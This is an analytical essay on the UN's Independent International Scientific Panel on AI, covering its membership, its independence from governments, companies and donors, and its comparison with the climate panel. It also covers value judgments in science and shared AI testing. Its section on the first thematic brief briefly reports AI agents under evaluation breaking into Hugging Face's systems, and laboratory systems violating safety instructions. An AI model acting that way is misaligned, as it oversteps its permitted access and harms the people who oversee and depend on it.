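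The resolution contains no rules on how the Panel should reach decisions, who should read its members' declarations of interest, or what should happen when a member has a conflict. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments adopted a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. By contrast, a plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science.

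The gap helps the Panel in one way, because governments never had the chance to give themselves a role in its rules. But it also leaves outsiders without written rules to hold the Panel to.

### Choosing 40 people

The UN accepted applications to the panel for five weeks in the autumn of 2025, and its *Open Call for Candidates* stated that the posts were unpaid. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications, Inquirer reported. Guterres then recommended 40 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 despite American opposition. Their term runs until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington office.

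The resolution required Guterres to weigh expertise, geography and gender, and to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. It barred UN employees from the panel and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

The Panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. The rule on nationality is based on citizenship rather than workplace, however. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists eight of the 40 in posts at American universities, and only two of those eight are American. Princeton has two members, one from Senegal and one from Latvia. Scientists who have moved abroad still know things about home that their new colleagues don't, but they share those colleagues' journals, grants and research fashions. The Panel is therefore somewhat less global than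 its list of countries suggests.

### How the Panel wrote its first report

The members held their first meeting online on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. They split into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join, and everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings.

In April the Panel's members met for three days in Madrid, where they settled the report's structure and formed a small editorial group to make urgent decisions. The Panel also met online more than 60 times. Ressa said at the launch that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, with figures through May. The report came out on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened.

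In Madrid the members also discussed what to do if one member's strong objection to a statement held up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the full text at the end and give a yes or no. Any dissent would appear at the back of the report, but nobody would have a veto. Bengio told the Assembly that no one had dissented.

In the disclaimer, the Panel claims only "a broad consensus among its members" and says it doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". Ressa went further at the launch and called the contents "the minimum we all agree on". Bengio had told the Assembly that consensus sometimes meant keeping to what a sufficient majority accepted, but he didn't say how many people that was.

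A reader therefore can't tell whether 25 or 40 members supported a particular sentence. The final yes or no doesn't show this, because a member who thinks one paragraph is wrong will probably still approve the 58-page report. Britain's delegate asked on 19 June whether the Panel would publish its methodology. Neither co-chair answered from the podium, and the Preliminary Report covers the process in two short paragraphs.

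The report is also formally preliminary. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* had promised the first annual report for July 2026, but Bengio told the Assembly that it would come in 2027. The Panel assessed other people's research and left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication, so outsiders had not yet checked its assessment in any organized way. Gill, the UN's digital envoy, therefore overstated the case when he described the realities in the report as "independently verified" in a United Nations press release.

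### Governments

Negotiators argued most sharply over the Panel's independence from governments. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

A country that can neither build nor inspect advanced AI has reason to worry about experts who answer to nobody, since most of them will have trained and worked in the places that do build it. Oweke also argues more generally that nobody believes the science if governments interfere too much, and that governments may find it irrelevant if scientists cut themselves off completely.

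The richer countries largely got what they wanted on the text. No government approves what the Panel writes. Each member has also promised, as a UN "expert on mission", not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Governments therefore have less formal power over the Panel's text than over the climate panel's.

Member states keep power over the panel's membership and future. At the appointment debate, Ukraine warned of a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, chairs his country's national AI ethics commission and works for the bank Sberbank. Japan's member, Yutaka Matsuo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under the Japanese Cabinet Office. Such posts do not show that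 anyone takes orders, but serving in a "personal capacity" requires some members to keep two roles separate.

A clause at the end of the resolution allows the Assembly to reconsider the terms of reference of both the Panel and the Global Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027. Panel members' terms last until 2029, so governments can rewrite the Panel's job halfway through those terms, in the same year that they receive its first full report. This gives members who want the Panel to survive some reason to avoid offending governments.

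Governments also lobby the Panel openly. On 19 June, India asked for equal attention to AI's benefits, Russia wanted the focus on the interests of the "global majority", and France urged the Panel not to be afraid of sounding the alarm. The European Union suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs. Ressa answered that interest is healthy but interference is not. That is a fair distinction, and competing requests made in front of a full chamber are probably the least dangerous kind. But the Panel blurred that distinction slightly by saying in the Preliminary Report that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

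### Companies

Nearly every government agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies. Companies fund much of the world's AI research, which shifts its focus toward products and away from the effects on society. But Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavorable research by their staff. The members' page lists the four at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce, and lists nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

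There is a decent case for including members with industry experience, since a panel without them would be easier to fool. Companies publish only part of what they know about their systems, and someone who works with those systems can tell the other members when a published claim looks odd.

An employee who signs a finding that embarrasses their employer risks consequences that a professor wouldn't face. Four employees can't outvote 36 colleagues, and the rules don't let them veto a report, but in a group that seeks consensus under a deadline, a few determined objectors can argue over a sentence for so long that the others soften it. Ressa told the Assembly that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and the most negotiation. No evidence has emerged that company employees did this, and nobody outside the Panel could tell if they had.

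The resolution requires candidates to disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so once appointed. Ressa said the Panel had added confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who may attend meetings or see documents. She said members raise concerns about undue influence very openly within the Panel.

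Disclosure within the Panel informs only its 40 members. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares the Panel's transparency with that of three other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts members' declarations of interests in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. When the Preliminary Report came out, the public could not read the AI Panel members' declarations and the Panel had described no such committee, so it had disclosed less than the least open of the three.

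Tucker and colleagues also raise a more fundamental objection than the one about the Panel's membership. The Panel warns that developers test their own models, but it relies heavily on figures from developers, or from groups close to them, to show how capable those models are. One of their examples is weak, because the estimate of how fast the length of AI's software tasks is doubling came from METR, an evaluator that does not build the models. But the general point holds, and removing the four company employees would not solve the problem, because a panel of forty professors would still have to use the same company data. The Panel can only say plainly where each number comes from and how far it trusts it.

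### The UN's own staff

Governments wanted to protect the Panel from the UN as well. Oweke describes UN agencies that compete for shrinking donations, fight over responsibilities, and lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates. Governments therefore meant to limit the UN's role to logistics and administration. They were also unwilling to make the digital office the secretariat, and in the resolution they asked Guterres to draw on the whole UN system.

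The digital office still had a central role. It had helped to review the applicants, and Gill, who runs it, coordinates the secretariat. The Preliminary Report lists eight of his staff under coordination, fundraising and communications. Other UN bodies supplied nine rapporteurs. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. They answer to the Panel on content and to the university on administration, which is sensible, though the university is also part of the UN.

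According to the Panel's FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. Nothing in the public record contradicts this. But a skeptic would point to the Panel's discussion of how AI developers, governments and scientists should talk to one another. The Panel lists the existing summits and standards bodies, calls each of them partial, and then describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option". This may well be correct, and many governments agree, but it is also the conclusion a UN office with an interest in AI governance would want. It would be more credible if the UN had housed the secretariat at a university or a national academy of science.

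Guterres left the launch before the questions "in full respect for the panel's independence", but he had already told the press which "single lesson" to draw from the report.

### Funders

In its report, the Panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says it could not have done its work without these four donors. The resolution encourages voluntary contributions "made public in the interest of full transparency", a standard the list of names barely meets. Tucker and colleagues note that it gives no amounts, no conditions, and no split between money and help in kind. They say this is not evidence of capture, but they find it awkward that a panel which warns about concentrated AI power should depend on three rich governments and a fund rooted in technology wealth.

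On 19 June, Bengio told the Assembly that meetings like the one in Madrid were vital and asked the delegates to keep paying for them. The panel is unpaid and has no budget of its own, so it needs outside funding, but it may have to criticize the conduct of the governments it asks. Tucker and colleagues suggest that donors pay into a common pool, so that no country's money is tied to a particular piece of work.

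Their article also shows that disclosure takes little effort and lets readers judge for themselves. In a few lines at the end, they explain that Dignum sat on the advisory group that recommended creating the Panel, and that the European Union and the Wallenberg foundation fund their laboratory. The editors add that the Omidyar Network has given money to the publication.

In late September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies it assesses. Such ties are a good reason to publish the declarations, but they do not show that anyone softened a finding. Four days before Ahmed's report, the Panel had published a harsh assessment of an incident at OpenAI.

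However, a donor might influence the choice of subject without changing any finding. Tucker and colleagues ask why the report gives so much prominence to the most advanced AI and to catastrophe, and note that this matches the research interests of some of the best-known members. The complaint seems overstated, since five of the report's eight main findings concern unequal access, weak institutions, damage to public information and human rights. But the Panel never explains how it chose or ranked its topics, so it cannot prove the critics wrong.

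When Guterres called the Panel "fully independent", he was therefore claiming more than he could know, or at least more than he could demonstrate. The Panel is well protected from governments that might want to edit its text, but the public has to rely on the Panel's own assurance that it is independent of companies and donors.

### The climate panel and the safety report

The UN had two older models to draw on. One was the climate panel, in which scientists assess the evidence and write the reports, while governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A full cycle takes six to seven years. Approval is slow and has become harder as climate change has become more political, but a government that has accepted a sentence finds it awkward to dispute it later.

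The other model is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. Britain commissioned it after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Its first full edition, in January 2025, drew on 100 experts nominated by 30 countries and several international organizations, according to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. An international expert panel advises Bengio under written principles and procedures, published with the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. The UN's Panel has a grander mandate but has published no equivalent principles or procedures.

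| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | The Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the text | Scientists write, governments approve the summary | An expert panel advises the chair | The members |
| Time per report | Six to seven years | About a year | Four months for the first, then a year |
| Subject | Climate change | Safety of advanced AI | All non-military AI |

The Panel's report is not independent of the AI safety report. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel had relied on the safety report's account of risks, and the Panel's report cites it repeatedly. When both describe the evidence dilemma, for example, the Panel is citing Bengio and colleagues, so a minister shouldn't count the agreement as two groups reaching the same conclusion separately.

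At the launch, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked whether the UN's new Panel was limited by being unable to recommend anything. She said that thirty years ago the climate panel had also mostly described and explained the science, that this hadn't worked, and that many of its experts had since joined the fight against climate change and told governments what to do. Bengio replied that other scientists are free to campaign, as he does himself, but that mixing values with facts distorts the facts. He mentioned the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries, and said that people who had seen it had advised a clean separation.

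The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a compromise in which an advisory council would review the annual report, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The UN instead chose a faster process with less government involvement, so governments have little stake in the result and can ignore it with few consequences.

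The UN had no real choice but to have the panel report quickly. A report on AI written on the six-year cycle of climate reports would be out of date by the time it was published. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will double at least ten times in six years, growing more than a thousandfold.

But haste caused problems beyond a muddled disclaimer and a reference list that includes the same paper twice in a row. The Panel had no time for outside review on the scale that the climate panel allows, or to explain how sure it was of each claim. Tucker and colleagues want it to attach standard confidence levels to its findings and print competing views side by side. The Panel itself says its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements. It probably couldn't do this in six weeks of writing, but it could in an annual report with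 a full year to prepare.

### The first thematic brief

The Panel moved faster still with its first thematic brief, which it issued on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief covered an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the breach to between May and July.

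In July the Panel had planned briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, while leaving room for pressing issues. The choice of a recent incident suggests that the members set the priorities themselves rather than follow governments' lists. The brief also updated the July Preliminary Report, which had described AI systems violating safety instructions in laboratories. Twelve weeks later, in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio pointed to a real system that combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and a permissive environment.

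No body with a six-year cycle could have done that. But the Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke had warned in June that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The Panel is careful in places and declines to predict a severe loss of control, but elsewhere in the same announcement it declares that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a lot to conclude from one incident, even alongside the wider research the brief reviews. Officials used to the climate panel may not realize that a Panel document can be closer to a first draft.

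### Was it a shared baseline?

Two Americans, two Chinese, a Russian, an Iranian and an Israeli all worked on the Preliminary Report, and none of them registered a dissent. In that respect, the report came closer to the baseline Guterres had promised than a skeptic would have expected. Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. People from rival countries can evidently agree on a description of AI, at least when they don't also have to agree on what to do about it.

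The Panel's report probably matters most to countries without experts of their own. Morocco's delegate told the Assembly that governments had until then learned about AI from the companies making it. The safety report, published five months earlier, had already covered much of the material on capabilities and risks, but the Panel added a good deal on languages, farming, schools and poorer countries. The Panel also had a mandate from every UN member state, which the safety report, commissioned by Britain, lacks.

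As a basis for the "smarter, risk-based guardrails" that Guterres wanted, it is thinner. The Panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether AI's gains on individual tasks add up to growth across an economy
- what AI will do to jobs
- how much it helps people outside governments to make chemical or biological weapons
- how much energy, water and material it uses over its whole life
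- what its global supply chain does to the places involved
- whether existing rules and other governance instruments work
- how its effects on individuals add up to effects on a society

Several of these are questions a minister would ask first. Guterres had said that science would give early warning about labor markets, but the Panel reports that the research on them allows no clear conclusion. The gap about rules is worse for his argument, because a government can learn from the report that a danger exists without learning which rule would reduce it. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that people rarely measure the results.

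It was right to admit this. A minister who knows that nobody can yet forecast the effect on jobs can be suspicious of a company or campaigner who claims to. But countries that share a list of unknowns will each fill in the blanks with their own guesses. The baseline covers what AI systems can do, who controls them and some of the harm they have already caused, but not yet how large most of the effects will be or which measures work against them. Even the part about capabilities needs replacing every year because the field moves so fast.

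## What it means that science informs but humans decide

Guterres used "Science informs, but humans decide" to make two claims. The first is that scientists should supply evidence and leave policy to people who answer to the public. The second is that software may advise on a decision, but a person should make it. The wording fits neither claim perfectly. Scientists are humans too, so a committee of professors could run AI policy by itself without contradicting the sentence. The second claim also covers software such as credit-scoring programs, which people wouldn't normally call "science".

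In New Delhi, Guterres moved from a claim about science to a claim about machines without saying so. Before he said that science informs but humans decide, he had been talking about governments and their need for evidence. Right after it, he turned to human control and to algorithms in courts, hospitals and banks. He made the claim about machines explicitly in July, when he opened the Global Dialogue in Geneva. He said that in every high-stakes decision "machines can inform, but humans must decide", and added "and answer" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). His examples were justice, health care and policing; in February he had named credit instead of policing.

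A country could follow one claim and ignore the other, and each needs its own justification. Ministers should decide policy because the public can remove them. That reason doesn't apply to radiologists, who are not elected. A patient who wants a doctor to make the diagnosis has other reasons, such as wanting somebody to explain it and take responsibility if it is wrong.

### Why scientists should leave policy to others

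The argument about scientists has three premises:

1. Evidence alone does not settle what a government ought to do.
2. A choice between risks depends on which harms people mind most.
3. People who answer to the public should make such choices.

The Panel's discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, illustrates the first two. The United Nations' Preliminary Report notes that a country using such a model can keep sensitive data at home and that the developer cannot cut off access. But users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer can neither see nor stop misuse. Given the same facts, a government that fears foreign pressure may prefer open models, while one whose hospitals have just suffered a cyberattack may prefer closed ones.

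The last premise is a reasonable ideal, but at the UN, "humans decide" means that governments decide. According to the UN transcript, Ressa told reporters on 1 July that 74% of the world is under autocratic rule. Many people therefore cannot remove the officials who make these choices for them. Private companies also make many of the decisions. They produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and the Panel points out that they often decide on safeguards and on what to release. Giving 40 scientists control might make the decisions better informed, but it would not make them more accountable.

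### The rule against recommendations

The Panel describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio said that recommendations would make the Panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa admitted that this might sound like a cop-out, but said it was why governments in Washington, Beijing and Manila could all use the report.

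If the Panel had recommended testing before release, a government that opposed such tests would have had a reason to attack the findings behind the recommendation, or the scientists who wrote them. If the Panel reports only how models behave, the same government can accept the findings and argue about the policy elsewhere.

The co-chairs found the rule hard to keep. Bengio told the reporters that countries without advanced models had "no chance" of managing the problem alone, and said he would let the reporters draw their own conclusions about the other options. When a Reuters reporter suggested that it would take a broader initiative, he replied, "I didn't say it, but yeah." Ressa said that governments should regulate the machinery of persuasion rather than police individual content, which is a policy recommendation.

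### How much evidence is enough?

Some philosophers of science think that scientists can't keep values out of their results even if they never recommend anything. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known argument for this. He was not impressed by the usual complaints that scientists are only human and study what they care about. Defenders of value-free science can reply that such things happen outside the scientific method. Rudner's own argument concerns a step inside it. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, sets it out roughly as follows:

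1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist has to decide that it is probable enough.
3. Deciding what is probable enough takes a value judgment.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgments as scientists.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how much confidence the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had required before ruling out an uncontrollable chain reaction. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

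In an invented example for AI, regulators want to know whether a chatbot responds properly to suicidal teenagers. They agree that a chatbot is unsafe if it mishandles 1% of these conversations, and good if it mishandles only 0.1%. To pass, it must handle a fixed number of simulated conversations without a mistake. The unsafe chatbot gets each one right with a probability of 0.99, so its chance of passing a test of 300 conversations is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

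| Conversations required | Chance that the unsafe chatbot passes | Chance that the good chatbot fails |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | 10% | 21% |
| 300 | 5% | 26% |
| 459 | 1% | 37% |

Suppose a new chatbot gets through exactly 300 conversations without a mistake. A regulator who requires 300 would call it safe. A regulator who requires 459 would not, and would have to treat it as unsafe if the only choices were to approve or refuse. They have the same data, and neither has miscalculated. The stricter regulator worries more about approving a chatbot that might fail a suicidal teenager, and the other worries more about withholding one that might help. Scientists often use 5% as their cut-off, but Rudner quoted a line from a statistics textbook that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

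In Geneva, Guterres took the stricter side by proposing a pledge that would require companies to prove an AI system is safe before children can use it. In doing so, he accepted that some useful products will arrive late. He made this choice openly and was entitled to make it as a political official, whereas the Panel's own rule would have prevented it from making the choice for him.

### Probabilities instead of verdicts

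Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same reasoning. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and instead say how probable each one is, leaving the decision to whoever has to act on it.

His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the batch is clean than a vet treating a pet monkey, so no single verdict suits both. If scientists applied the doctor's standard to everyone, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. Both the doctor and the vet can use a probability that the batch is clean.

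In the chatbot example, the testers would publish the 300 clean conversations and the error rates, and each regulator would apply its own standard. This would suit a panel that serves 193 governments with different priorities. It also gives the Panel a good reason to attach confidence levels to its findings, as its critics have asked.

Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious problems. Physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, as laws with no probability attached, and he had no satisfactory theory for calculating one. Rudner had also already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted this objection among the weightiest and conceded that the difficulties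 might be fatal.

In practice, Rudner's answer seems less damaging than it looks. If the Panel said a model was 80 to 90% likely to be safe when the right figure was 78%, it would mislead a minister much less than if it simply called the model safe.

Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, raises a more practical problem. Scientists make many choices before they arrive at a probability, and the people who use the result never see those choices. She discusses a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Experts examined the same slides of the female rats' livers three times, first for the original study, then for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and came up with different tumor counts. The seven pathologists who did the last count could not agree, so they voted and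 called it a consensus when four had the same view. After that count, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

Dioxin will look more dangerous if a pathologist counts every borderline growth as cancer than if they count them all as harmless. Researchers can normally reduce this problem by hiding which animals received the chemical, but here the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which animals had been dosed. Chatbot tests have borderline cases too. For example, if a chatbot gives a teenager a helpline number and then changes the subject, somebody has to decide whether to count that as a mistake.

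Douglas thinks scientists' values can affect how much evidence they demand, but wanting a chemical to be harmless is not evidence that it is. She concludes that scientists should consider the consequences of being wrong. This is hard to reconcile with Guterres's sentence, because a pathologist who weighs public health against the cost to industry is making part of a political decision. The Panel could reduce the conflict by telling governments how researchers counted the doubtful cases and whether counting them differently would have changed the result. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make.

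More data can also help. If testers ran 2,000 conversations and allowed up to eight mistakes, both error rates in the example would be below 1%, and the strict and lenient regulators would nearly always agree. Toxicologists can seldom afford samples that large, because a two-year study of 200 rats costs about $3 million by Douglas's estimate. Simulated conversations are much cheaper, but running more of them won't help if real teenagers talk differently from simulated ones.

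The same argument makes it harder to separate machines that inform from people who decide. A program that marks a scan as suspicious or a borrower as high-risk applies a cut-off, and whoever set the cut-off has already judged which mistake is worse. A program that gave the doctor or loan officer a probability instead, as Jeffrey would have advised, would leave more of the decision to them.

### The honest broker

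In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Roger Pielke distinguishes four roles a scientist can choose when talking to politicians. American Scientist explains them with his example of a visitor who wants to know where to eat. A "pure scientist" describes a healthy diet. A "science arbiter" answers the visitor's questions, like a hotel concierge. An "issue advocate" recommends a favorite restaurant, and an "honest broker" provides information on all the restaurants.

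An honest broker clarifies or widens the options so that somebody else can choose. Pielke thinks committees do this better than individuals, who have their own biases and rarely know everything relevant. According to 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, he argues that when the science is uncertain and people disagree about values, scientists can only be advocates or honest brokers. Much of AI policy involves both uncertain science and disagreement about values.

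He objects to "stealth" advocates, who promote a policy while claiming only to report the science, but not to scientists who campaign openly. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that he accused the UN's climate panel of stealth advocacy.

An honest broker still has some power over the decision, because no list of options is complete and whoever writes it influences what a minister will consider. But a minister can more easily ask for another option than spot a value judgment hidden in a tumor count.

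At the launch, Ressa said the Panel gives governments "the evidence and the options", which is close to Pielke's definition. The Panel does this well when it compares four ways of releasing a model, from fully closed to fully open development. For each, it sets out how much control outsiders get and how far the developer can limit misuse, without saying which is best.

### Where the Panel recommends anyway

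Elsewhere the Panel is less careful. It writes that AI agents are a step change that "demands action" and that legal incentives "are needed" for companies to develop safer systems. It also calls a move from moderating content to regulating system design "the most urgent governance shift required".

The Panel could defend "are needed" as a statement about means and ends. Someone who says you need a ladder to reach a shelf isn't telling you to reach for it. On this reading, the Panel claims only that companies won't make their systems safe enough without legal pressure. That may well be true, but it is a claim about which policies work, and the Panel admits in the same report that the evidence on this is limited.

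"Demands action" is harder to defend. The Panel argues that institutions built to oversee ordinary software do not fit agents that can cause harm without an identifiable human involved. To conclude that this demands action, it must add a value judgment that preventing the harm is worth the drawbacks of acting. It comes close to making that judgment when it says society should make sure it does not build and deploy systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". Most people would agree with the sentiment, but taken literally it would rule out any system that might cause a catastrophe, however small the chance and however useful the system, and many governments would reject so strict a policy.

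The Panel even argues against one option, banning minors from all generative AI, on the grounds that a ban would conflict with useful applications in education and health care and would not protect adults. Governments ought to know about the lost benefits, but the remark about adults is a poor objection, because measures to protect children don't usually protect adults. An honest broker would have compared the ban with the alternatives and estimated the harms each would prevent and the drawbacks each would have.

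These few sentences in a long report are too open to count as stealth, but they give a government that dislikes the findings an excuse to dismiss them, which the rule was supposed to prevent. The Panel could avoid this by writing conditionally, for example: "A government that wants to reduce this harm has the following options, and this is the evidence for each."

### From philosophical debates to technical coordination

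Guterres hoped that shared evidence could replace philosophical debate with technical coordination, but whether it can depends on what countries disagree about. Pielke observes that an expert's proper role is very different when a tornado is approaching than when a country is setting its abortion policy. Everyone in the tornado's path wants to survive, so a good forecast practically settles what they should do. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate could agree on every medical fact and still be just as far apart on policy.

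Disputes about AI often contain some of each:

| Dispute | What data could show | What people would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and teenagers | How often a chatbot mishandles a crisis | How many mistakes to accept |
| Open-weight models | How easily users can remove safeguards | Whether independence is worth the added misuse |
| Jobs | Who loses work and who gains income | What the winners owe the losers |
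| Surveillance | How accurately a system identifies people | Whether the state should watch them at all |

Better data can even sharpen a dispute about values. People who care about privacy and people who only care about catching criminals may both oppose a surveillance system that makes many mistakes, but they will probably disagree about it once it works.

People still disagree about the facts on jobs. The forecasts in the Preliminary Report range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output grows tenfold and wages fall sharply. Bengio told reporters that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have different ideas of what AI will be able to do. But in a large survey of experts that the Panel cites, most of the disagreement remained even within a given scenario for AI progress, because the experts disagreed about how labor markets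 would adapt. Governments mainly need better forecasts of AI's abilities if Bengio is right, and better research on labor markets if the survey is right. Scientists from different countries could usefully work on both questions together without first agreeing on what a fair economy looks like.

Countries can also agree on a practice for different reasons. Guterres's child safety pledge would require an AI system to stop when a child shows signs of distress and connect the child to a person who can help. A religious conservative and a secular liberal could both support that without agreeing about the family or the state.

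Guterres himself continued to engage in philosophical debate. In Geneva he said that human rights were "not negotiable" and called weapons that kill without human control "morally repugnant". These are moral positions that more data from the Panel could not have established.

Technical coordination can also hide a value judgment. Suppose an international committee made 300 clean conversations the standard for chatbots. Health ministries would receive the number as a technical specification, although the committee had chosen it by weighing the risk of passing bad chatbots against the risk of failing good ones. Officials who answer to the public would only be applying the experts' decision. In remarks quoted by the Ecological Society of America, Pielke says that public debates over climate change often look technical when they are about who should have authority. Countries could keep that authority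 by sharing the test and its results while setting their own pass marks, but then a chatbot approved in one country could fail in another.

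## Fragmented rules and interoperable tests

Countries can set different pass marks for a chatbot and still have compatible rules. If one country allows errors in 5% of cases and another in 3%, a company can satisfy both by meeting the 3% limit. But if one country requires the company to keep users' conversations for inspectors and the other requires it to delete them, no single version of the product is legal in both. Guterres probably had both situations in mind when he warned of fragmentation.

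Guterres proposed interoperability as the remedy for fragmented rules. He said shared science would lead to shared tests, which a start-up in New Delhi could use to sell abroad, and that "safety can travel with the technology". How realistic this is depends on what countries would share.

### Four things that countries can share

Suppose the start-up sells a chatbot that tells patients how urgently they need a doctor. Governments could share four things that affect its chances abroad:

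- Terms: they agree on what counts as an error, for example whether it includes sending a patient with a cold to hospital.
- Test methods: they use the same cases and score the answers in the same way.
- Acceptance of results: a Brazilian regulator relies on a test by an Indian laboratory instead of repeating it.
- Rules: they allow the same error rate and impose the same duties on the seller.

Guterres expected shared test methods to lead to interoperability. They help because a Brazilian regulator, for example, can then know how an Indian laboratory ran a test. But the regulator also has to trust the laboratory, and Brazilian law has to allow the use of foreign results. Until both conditions are met, a start-up may have to repeat the same test in every country.

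Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister who closed the session, stated the goal more carefully, asking for "standardized evaluation methodologies that work across different regulatory contexts", according to the Digital Watch transcript. This wording assumes that the rules will stay different. She also said that countries largely agree on principles such as transparency and fairness, and that the difficulty is putting them into practice.

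### The start-up's costs

Suppose the start-up wants to sell in five markets. In this invented example, a test costs $200,000, and filing the paperwork costs another $40,000 in each market.

| What the five markets do | Cost of tests | Cost of filing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each requires its own test | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Three accept one test, two require their own | $600,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
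| All accept one test | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| All accept one test, but four add a $50,000 local check | $400,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |

The $800,000 difference between the first case and the third comes entirely from the governments accepting the same test. If the five governments agreed on a method but each still required its own test, the start-up would save little more than some preparation work.

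AI products also change often, which makes a shared test more valuable. If the start-up replaces the model behind its chatbot twice a year and must retest each time, retesting costs $2 million a year if every market requires its own test and $400,000 if all accept the same one.

Suppose the chatbot then gives bad advice in 4% of the test cases. Every regulator trusts that figure, but the chatbot passes where the law allows 5% and fails where the limit is 3%. The start-up has paid for one test instead of five and knows where it can sell, but because the legal limits still differ, it has to improve the product or give up the stricter markets.

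The 4% figure is also imprecise. If the laboratory found 20 errors in 500 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.6% to 6.1%, so a second test could give a result on the other side of either limit. Governments that want to accept one another's results therefore have to agree on the number of cases and on how to treat a borderline score.

### The rules that companies face now

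AI laws differ, for example, in how quickly developers must report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures somebody. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

The two laws do not contradict each other on the deadline, since a company can obey both by telling everyone within 72 hours. Writing two reports is a nuisance, and New York receives an account of an accident that the company has had only three days to investigate. The second report may well be worth the trouble, because a fast report is better for warning others and a slower one is better for explaining what went wrong.

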